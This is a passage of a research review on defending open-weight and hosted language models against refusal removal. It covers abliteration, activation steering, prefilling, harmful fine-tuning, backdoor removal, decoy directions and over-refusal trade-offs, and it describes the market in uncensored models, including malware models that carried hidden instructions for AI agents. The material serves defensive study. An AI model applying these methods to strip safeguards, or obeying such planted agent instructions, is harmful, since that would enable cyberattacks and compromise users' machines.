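They added this training to refusal training and to a similar procedure that disturbs the input vectors. On Llama-3 8B, a judge model scored the results as follows.

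| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of benign requests. The full method was best or tied for best in every row, but ordinary refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR. The Llama-3 experiment did not separate the effect of disturbing inner layers from that of disturbing the input vectors.

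All six attacks work through text, so these results do not show how well the method resists someone who changes activations on purpose, even though it trains on disturbed activations. The researchers also jailbroke the trained Llama-3 manually by asking about a weapon as if for a school history lesson. They warn that many of the answers their judge labelled harmful may not have been harmful. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

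Latent adversarial training can also remove some backdoors when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that behaved harmfully when a prompt contained a secret word and trained them to prefer harmless answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With one of the triggers present, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training and to 2.7 with latent training added. Adding latent training helped with all five backdoors and reduced MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

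This works because the inner attacker can find the hidden behaviour directly in the activations, without the word that normally triggers it. The developer still needs a rough idea of what that behaviour is to supply harmful examples. A backdoor that makes the model insert flawed code would require different examples from one that makes it answer dangerous questions.

The method also made unlearned knowledge harder to restore. After a model had unlearned biology and computer security material, repeated fine-tuning on only two relevant examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance. With latent training, the same fine-tuning recovered less, but still most of the loss (59.9%).

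### Does it protect against changes to activations?

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent training gave no benefit against directional ablation when the attacker computed the refusal direction from the trained model itself. They compared three versions of Llama-2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained with untargeted perturbations at its fourth layer, and one trained with perturbations to its input embeddings. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, the standard model refused 20.4% of 520 harmful requests, the latent-trained model 16.9% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%.

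The difference between the first two could be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Embedding training did clearly better, but even that model refused fewer than half of the requests.

Training against disturbances concentrated refusal in fewer directions rather than spreading it over many. In the latent-trained model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with about 54% in the standard model. The researchers suggest that this made refusal easier to capture in one vector. The latent-trained model's vector was also the most effective one against the other two models. Vectors from those models worked less well against the latent-trained model, so an evaluation that reused one of them would have made the defence look better than it was.

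This evidence comes from one model and an early form of the training, so the targeted version might do better. Still, there is no strong reason to expect that a model trained to resist small additions at one layer will also resist an edit that removes a whole component at every layer.

Gu and colleagues developed a variant for steering attacks, which they call Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT). They first collected 4,862 cases in which adding a random vector at a particular layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. For each case, they add a new random vector $\tilde{\delta}$ at the layer where the attack had worked and train the model to give its original safe answer $y$ anyway:

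$$\tilde{h}^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \tilde{\delta}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(g_\theta(\tilde{h}^{(l)}),\, y\big)$$

where CE is the usual loss for predicting text. There is no inner optimisation, since the vectors are random, so training is cheap. It took only 20 steps, and for the three chat models it was at most about 40% slower than ordinary fine-tuning.

To protect general ability, Gu and colleagues then take a weighted average of the trained and original weights. They give the trained weights the largest share they can, up to half, without lowering the model's score on a common-sense reasoning test by more than 5 percentage points. The table shows GSM8K scores and steering success averaged over the most vulnerable layer and the nearest tested layer on either side.

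| Chat model | Steering success, before | Steering success, after | Share of trained weights in the mix | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 57% | 22% | 50% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 35% | 28% | 10% | 82% | 79% |

The result for Llama-3.1 8B was probably weak because the averaging kept only a tenth of the change from training. Keeping more would have reduced the model's reasoning ability too much, so its trade-off between safety and usefulness was much worse than its GSM8K score implies.

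Training changed which layer was most vulnerable in all three models. Gu and colleagues worry that the defence could become "whack-a-mole", with each round of training moving the weakness to another layer. But attacks succeeded less often at most layers after training, including many they had not trained. In Qwen, the success rate at the weakest layer fell from 36% before training to 13% after.

A more serious limitation is that the tests used random vectors, the same kind as in training. Gu and colleagues do not report how the trained models perform against their stronger, gradient-based vectors. Given what happened to circuit breakers, the table's figures are best read as results against an attacker who does not adapt.

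### What deployed models use

The clearest public evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns systems that monitor a model, rather than ones that retrain it to withstand internal changes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the deployment of activation probes in public versions of Gemini. These probes are small classifiers that detect misuse by reading the model's activations while it runs. Earlier probes often failed on very long inputs, so the researchers designed new ones to handle them. They got the best accuracy for the compute used by pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

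According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's system of classifiers refused 0.05% of production requests and needed a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

Public evidence that a deployed assistant uses representation rerouting is hard to find, and the papers on latent adversarial training and LAPT describe only research models. Developers rarely publish their full training methods, so some may use these techniques without saying so. Even probes are not yet common. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) attributes this to practical problems, including the computing overhead of checking every token and the difficulty of telling legitimate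 security work from an attack.

Zou and colleagues' own comparison suggests why a provider might still prefer probes to rerouting. With the threshold set so that both defences refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, a small neural-network probe cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. The probe does not change the model's weights, and a provider can replace it without retraining the model. But the attackers in that test did not know about the probe, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier work in which detectors that read activations were also defeated by attackers who adapted to them.

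## Keeping refusal in open weights

A probe can protect only a hosted model, because someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe. For open-weight models, several research groups have tried to make refusal survive abliteration, the permanent deletion of a refusal direction from the weights. Most of these groups tested their defence against one version of the attack, and the defences often do much worse against other versions.

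### Carrying out the attack during training

The most direct approach is to delete the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT deletes it from the activations on some training examples. DeepRefusal deletes it at random, so that the model learns to rebuild a refusal after the deletion. According to Young, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%, and DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95%.

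Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which edits the weights during training as a real attacker would. It computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where deleting it makes harmful answers most likely. It makes that edit on a temporary copy of the model, with weights $\tilde\theta$, and calculates a loss on harmful answers $y^-$:

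$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}} = -\log\Big(\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(y^-),\, y^-\big) + \varepsilon\Big)$$

CE is the usual loss for predicting text, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The ART loss is low when the edited copy predicts harmful answers badly. The method computes the gradient on the copy but applies it to the original weights. A second loss trains the unedited model to respond safely.

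ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1 8B. The test was demanding because the attacker could try every layer at three strengths on each request and needed only one success. But the defended Gemma model refused 11% of harmless instructions, compared with none before.

### Longer refusals

Chat models usually refuse in a short, formulaic sentence. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this habit concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal describes the topic neutrally, then declines and gives an ethical reason. For example, if a user asks how to fake an email address for phishing, the refusal begins by explaining what email spoofing is.

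They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers. They then computed a new refusal direction from each trained model and deleted it. All three trained models had refused every harmful prompt before the deletion.

| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original model | Refusals after abliteration, trained model | MMLU of trained model, before and after abliteration |
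|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

One plausible explanation is that the attack computes its direction from the end of the prompt, when an ordinary model is about to refuse. At that point, a model trained this way is about to describe the topic, and it declines only several sentences later. An attacker could instead compute the direction from the point in the answer where the model declines, but the paper does not test this.

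The refusal rates may also be somewhat too high. A judge model labelled each response safe or unsafe, so a response that gave the neutral overview without declining would presumably count as a refusal. Gibberish might also count as one, and about 11% of the trained Llama model's responses were incoherent after abliteration.

### Planting a false direction

Two other methods leave the model's refusals unchanged and try to make the attacker delete the wrong vector. Truong (2026) describes one of them, AMRA, in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*. On a harmful prompt, certain matrices write a refusal component to the residual stream. AMRA edits these matrices to write a small random vector, the alias, instead. It also edits the matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original component.

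Truong measures the result with a refusal score, which is positive when the model tends to refuse. After abliteration, Gemma-2 9B scored −16.0 without the defence and −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly worked. The defence also cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.2% to 33.6%. Llama-3 8B scored 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the score without it was still clearly positive, which suggests the attack had mostly failed even on the undefended model.

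Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a second, stronger signal for the attacker to find. They estimate the refusal direction and choose a few neurons in the feed-forward steps that contribute little to the output. They rewire each neuron to read $a$, the component of its input along the refusal direction, and to write along a perpendicular decoy direction $u$:

$$\delta = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

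Here $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from near 0 for large negative inputs to near 1 for large positive ones. When $a$ is large and positive, as on a typical harmful prompt, the neuron writes a large vector that grows with the square of $a$, but it writes almost nothing when $a$ is near zero or negative. Harmful and harmless prompts therefore differ mainly along $u$. If their averages differed by 2 units along the refusal direction and 10 along $u$, the attacker's vector would have a cosine similarity of only $2/\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.20$ to the refusal direction.

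Adding perpendicular decoys in random directions only reduced ablation's success rate on Llama-3 8B from 85.1% of requests to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore simulate the attack repeatedly and adjust the decoys until deleting the attacker's vector barely changes the model's output. This reduced the success rate to 1.8%. A run takes about two minutes on one processor because the model's other weights stay fixed.

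They also tried two stronger attacks. Heretic is an automated tool that searches for the combination of layers, strengths and directions that removes the most refusal. The other attack repeatedly deletes the direction and recomputes it, for up to eight rounds. The table gives success rates on Llama-3 8B.

| Defence | Plain ablation | Heretic, best of 200 trials | Repeated ablation, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|
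| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not given |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |
| Representation rerouting | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend, which also reshapes activations | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |

Heretic removed refusal from the ReFAT model almost as easily as from the undefended one, so a good result against plain ablation can be weak evidence that a defence works. The decoy row combines results from two versions of the defence. The last figure comes from a version with eight groups of decoy neurons, which the researchers designed for attackers who delete several directions. The other two figures come from a version that held attackers to a 4% success rate when they deleted one direction, but to only 39% when they deleted 16.

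Truong points out that these edits are useless if the attacker can get the original weights and abliterate those instead. The same is true of every defence a developer adds after training, so none can protect a model that is already public. Young describes a different kind of decoy, which lets the attacker remove refusal but makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false.

### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

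Even with a decoy, harmful and harmless prompts still produce clearly different activations, so an attacker who keeps looking may find the refusal direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Let $p$ be a prompt's component along the difference-in-means direction, $U$ a set of harmful prompts and $S$ a set of harmless ones. They define separability at a layer as

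$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two averages, and the denominator is the sum of the two groups' variances. Suppose three harmful prompts have components of 4, 5 and 6, and three harmless ones have 0, 1 and 2. The averages are 5 and 1 and each variance is 2/3, so $d = 4^2/(4/3) = 12$. If training changes the components to 0, 3 and 6 for the harmful prompts and −1, 2 and 5 for the harmless ones, the averages are 3 and 2 and each variance is 6. Then $d = 1^2/12 \approx 0.08$, and the groups overlap almost completely. Shrinking the activations alone doesn't lower $d$, because halving every component divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

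In each training step, INSEP draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It recomputes the direction from those prompts, as an attacker would, and adjusts a small adapter to reduce $d$. Other losses preserve the model's existing refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. They also train it to refuse even when its reply already begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is".

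On Llama-3.2 1B, training reduced the distance between the averages at one layer from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the spread within the groups from 0.39 to 1.33, so $d$ fell from about 15 to about 0.002. The trained model can still recognise harmful prompts, since another direction separated them from harmless ones almost perfectly. Deleting that direction did not stop the model from refusing, so the direction apparently reflects what the prompt is about and does not control refusal.

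### Seven defences on one benchmark

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edit the weights: plain ablation, its affine version, deletion of several directions found with a self-organising map, and Heretic. The fifth is prefilling. A classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1.

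A low harm score can mean that the defence works or that it has broken the model, because the classifier gives gibberish and evasive answers a low score too. Latent adversarial training reduced harm to 0.003 on Llama-3.2 1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts. The researchers therefore rank defences by a composite score:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

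Directness is the share of responses that try to answer the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The second factor uses only the worst of the three behaviour scores, so a high grammar score can't offset frequent refusals. AMRA had the lowest average harm on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.063, but only 52.7% of its responses were direct, and it kept 85% of the original MMLU score. Its composite was therefore about $0.937 \times 0.527 \times 0.85 \approx 0.42$, lower than the undefended model's.

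The table sets these results beside figures from the defences' own papers. For ReFAT, the figure is the one Young cites.

| Defence | Result in its own paper | Average harm, Qwen2.5 7B | Composite, Qwen2.5 7B | Average composite, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | this benchmark | 0.075 | 0.864 | 0.799 |
| ART | Abliteration success 99% → 65%, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.351 | 0.607 | 0.556 |
| Booster | Tested against fine-tuning only | 0.382 | 0.551 | 0.474 |
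| Latent adversarial training | No test of ablation | 0.355 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| None | – | 0.504 | 0.471 | 0.469 |
| Representation rerouting | Representation attack 91.2% → 8.7%, Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.459 | 0.563 |
| AMRA | Refusal score −16.0 → −1.3, Gemma-2 9B | 0.063 | 0.416 | 0.378 (seven models) |
| ReFAT | Ablation success 53% → 10%, Llama-3 8B | 0.696 | 0.291 | 0.391 |

Differences in tuning probably explain part of the gap between the published results and the benchmark. Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence on every model using that defence's default settings, which may suit only the models its developers worked on. Results from Muhamed and colleagues also suggest that tuning matters. Plain ablation succeeded 1.1% of the time against the released rerouted version of Llama-3 8B, but 77.6% against a rerouted Qwen3 8B that they trained themselves after trying a few settings.

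Brugere and colleagues also tried 100 settings each for INSEP and four of its rivals on Qwen2.5 7B, then fully scored each method's three best settings from a faster test. INSEP's best composite score was still the highest at 0.949, followed by rerouting at 0.763, AMRA at 0.743, ART at 0.730 and ReFAT at 0.398. Rerouting and AMRA were much closer to INSEP than with default settings, but ART and ReFAT were not much closer.

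INSEP's developers also chose the attacks and designed the composite. INSEP trains specifically against prefilling, one of the five attacks, but it still has the highest average without that attack, 0.789 to ART's 0.540. The attackers also estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlap INSEP's training data. In a check on Llama-3.2 1B with unrelated prompts, harm with INSEP was still 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

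More importantly, the researchers did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model. They did let an attacker on Llama-3.2 1B choose among the last five token positions of the prompt, whereas INSEP had trained only on the last. Harm under the worst attack rose from 0.146 in the main test to 0.328, but training on all five positions reduced it to 0.133. The benchmark also leaves out Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which optimises the weights without estimating a direction. Young warns that defences designed to mislead the attacker's estimate may lose their value against such methods. The benchmark did not include DeepRefusal, extended refusals or decoy directions either.

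### Training against fine-tuning

An attacker can also remove refusal by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, and tamper-resistant training tries to prevent that. The best-known method, TAR, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data at each step, as an attacker would, and then updates the original weights $\theta$ so that the attacked copy would still prefer refusals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

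The loss is an average over several simulated attacks. Another method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the weights until the gradient that improves harmful answers points opposite to the gradient that improves ordinary ones, so an attacker who follows the harmful gradient makes the model worse at everything else.

Kuo and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker skips fine-tuning and abliterates the model instead. The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1 8B.

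| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against the four defences designed to resist fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues explain that such defences are based on the assumption that the attacker has to teach the model something harmful, but stopping it from refusing is often enough.

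The result is better supported for SEAM than for TAR. In a separate experiment with a different judge, abliteration succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests against SEAM, depending on the test set, but on only 26% of one set against TAR. The paper also reports success rates of both 33% and 77% for what should be the same attack on TAR with HarmBench requests. TAR itself also damaged the model, reducing its MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

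In these success rates, a request counts as answered if any of 96 edits works. An attacker would prefer one good edit. Against SEAM, a single edit chosen using other prompts succeeded on 84% of one test set and 58% of another. On HarmBench it succeeded on 8%, but with ten edits chosen the same way, the rate rose to 93%.

Defences against abliteration likewise do little against fine-tuning. ART left the success rate of fine-tuning attacks unchanged, and after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, harm on Llama-3.2 1B was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks, mostly forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models. Five were versions of Llama-3 8B that other researchers had hardened with ReFAT, rerouting, TAR, latent adversarial training or a method related to rerouting. For every model, at least one attack raised harm above 0.74 on a scale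 from 0 to 1 while largely preserving the model's abilities. They also cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All these defences try to stop a model from using knowledge it has. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker who deletes its refusals gains much less. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than models with defences added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But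 they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

Changing the pretraining data may also make refusal harder to remove. Young cites a study of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version pretrained with the full set of safety measures resisted abliteration best.

Filtering is expensive to test because the developer has to train a model from scratch, and it can't be applied to knowledge the model needs for legitimate work. Hacking is a hard case because it relies on ordinary programming skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) connects the decision to concern that increasingly autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much worse.

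Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, including much more reinforcement learning. It was therefore not a test of filtered pretraining, since whatever the base had learned about hacking from its original data was presumably still there. The extra training also probably improved the general programming skills that hacking depends on. Even if K3.1 Pro refuses to help with an attack, someone who abliterates it would still get a model far more capable of hacking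 than its predecessor.

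## What the attacks mean for open-weight and hosted models

No defence built into a model's weights has withstood every attack researchers have tried on it. Developers therefore need other ways to respond after release, and they have many more if they run the model on their own servers. For example, Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, so it may learn of a weakness before many people exploit it. A developer can do almost none of this once someone has downloaded the model.

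| Measure after release | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | On every request | Only if the person running it wants to |
| Monitor activations | On every request | Only if the person running it wants to |
| Limit the number of attempts | Per account | Not possible |
| Cut off a user | Yes, until the user opens another account | Not possible |
| Fix a weakness | Replace the model for everyone | Publish a new version, while old copies stay in use |

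Limits on attempts are valuable because many of the highest success rates for internal attacks come from trying dozens of edits or answers per request and counting any success. Suppose each attempt works with probability $p$, and the provider detects it and closes the account with probability $q$, independently of whether it worked. The chance that the attacker succeeds at least once before losing the account is

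$$\frac{p}{p + q - pq}$$

If $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 20%, this is about 21%. On a downloaded model $q$ is zero and the fraction equals 1, so a patient attacker eventually succeeds. An attacker with five accounts on the hosted model would have a 69% chance, so a ban protects much less if new accounts are easy to get.

The same weights can also have different protection depending on who runs them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Baptista and Chen list the three layers of protection Z.ai described as systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring presumably run on Z.ai's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which abliteration removes.

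### Three ways past GLM-5.3's refusals

GLM-5.3 is a useful test case because it is very good at hacking. In a test on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, built one in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks their results down by method.

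| Method | Access required | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the task is an authorised security exercise | Text | 64% | Tried, and Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | An interface that allows this, or the weights | 92% | Not available to customers |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | Not available to customers |

Fasano and colleagues state that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Two of the three methods did not succeed because a customer can't attempt them. The comparison is good evidence that restricting access works, but it doesn't show whether Claude's refusals would survive abliteration. The false claim about a security exercise is the only method that was tested on the two models under similar conditions, and it worked on GLM-5.3 most of the time without any access to the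 weights. In this test, abliteration therefore added 36 percentage points to what a user could already achieve with text.

Abliterating GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that people who had done it before would need about 600 hours and $1,200. Arditi and colleagues had put the cost at less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware just to run. The gap between the two Anthropic figures also suggests that it spent much of the time working out how to do the edit. After the edit, the model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

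Only one person has to edit the weights, because others can copy the edited version as easily as the original. Vonk notes that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Running one takes more than a laptop, but a criminal group with a modest budget could rent the data-centre hardware it needs.

### The market in edited models

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of editing it themselves. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Uploaders choose these tags, so the total probably includes the same edited model in several file formats and misses edited models with other labels. The total is about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public model repositories that a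 security firm found when it scanned Hugging Face in November, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports.

Hugging Face's content policy, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces in part, restricts content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. This rule is hard to apply to an abliterated general-purpose model. The model will write malicious code if asked, but its creator may have wanted only to stop it from refusing harmless questions.

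Hugging Face seems to have enforced the rule unevenly. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other edited models stayed up, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Several models that other people advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up. The company did not respond when asked why it had removed only the one. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion. But a policy that relies on how uploaders describe their models is easy to evade, since an uploader can change the description and keep the same weights.

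Companies also sell access to edited models. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026 from which it had removed refusals by orthogonalisation. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, by its own account, held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety testing and hardening, so Abliteration's version appeared only a few days after the weights did. A spokesperson told Wright that Abliteration's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

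A company that hosts a model can filter requests and ban users, as Anthropic does, but only if it chooses to. Abliteration's customers reach the model through an interface, so the company could use the same safeguards. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, instead advertises a system in which customers set their own rules, with audits available and "zero retention by default". A provider that keeps no record of requests will find it much harder to notice a pattern of misuse.

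A ban by one such company might not achieve much, because AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model from several providers through a single interface, and switches providers automatically when one is unavailable. In the United States, Wright found no federal policy that requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The government's voluntary safety check for new models exempts open-source ones.

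### How much harm is documented?

Public evidence that an abliterated model has contributed to a real cyberattack is hard to find. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits being nervous about it. His argument covers open models in general, edited or not.

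Harm may lag behind capability partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal with the same page would still have to put it online and get people to visit it before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than it would be for hosted ones. A hosted provider can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. When attackers run a model on their own hardware, only they have the records, and investigators who recover malicious code usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

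The best-documented danger in this market is to people who download the models. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found five models on Hugging Face, all advertised as uncensored, that could infect a user's computer. Two had a Windows trojan attached to the model file, and three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup reports 2,428 total downloads by 27 November. The number of infections was probably much lower, because the two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of those downloads and had no working trigger until 26 November.

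This was ordinary malware and had nothing to do with activations or refusals, but the attackers were evidently relying on demand for uncensored models. The case also shows how little a platform can do after a model is released. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but one of the files was still available from another distributor, Ollama. Disabling the models also did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

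Open models also help defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face used an earlier model, GLM-5.2, against an attacker after a commercial model had refused to help. This supports the case for open weights, and for hosted models that refuse fewer legitimate requests, more than it supports abliteration. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool, claims most demand for edited models comes from legitimate research. That is plausible, but Weidmann has an obvious interest in the claim, and download counts don't show how people use the models.

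Andrew Arditi, whose work with colleagues made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". Arditi reportedly wants a middle way between models that the developer controls completely and models with almost every restriction removed.

### Interfaces that give hosted users more access

A hosted provider gives up some of its advantage when it lets customers send more than text prompts. Even letting them write the beginning of the model's reply can matter a great deal, as the 92% result for GLM-5.3 shows. Fine-tuning services go further, because they let customers change the weights without seeing them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples jailbroke GPT-3.5, a closed model.

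Steering services give customers limited write access to activations. The interpretability company Goodfire offered one called Ember, which let customers turn sparse-autoencoder features of Llama models up or down. Goodfire filtered out features it considered harmful. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with harmless features also weakens refusal, so this kind of filter doesn't remove every dangerous feature.

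A stricter filter would probably not have solved the problem. If a service had withheld every feature that made Llama comply with any of the harmful test requests, it could have offered only 183 of the 1,000 tested features, and even those might have weakened refusal on other requests, at a higher strength or in combination.

Checking the steered model's answers would be more practical for the provider, because a classifier can flag a harmful answer whichever feature produced it. The provider could also limit steering strength and close accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier. Ember added fairly little risk, since anyone could download the same Llama models and steer them privately. A similar service for a closed frontier model would give attackers a way to steer it that they couldn't get elsewhere.

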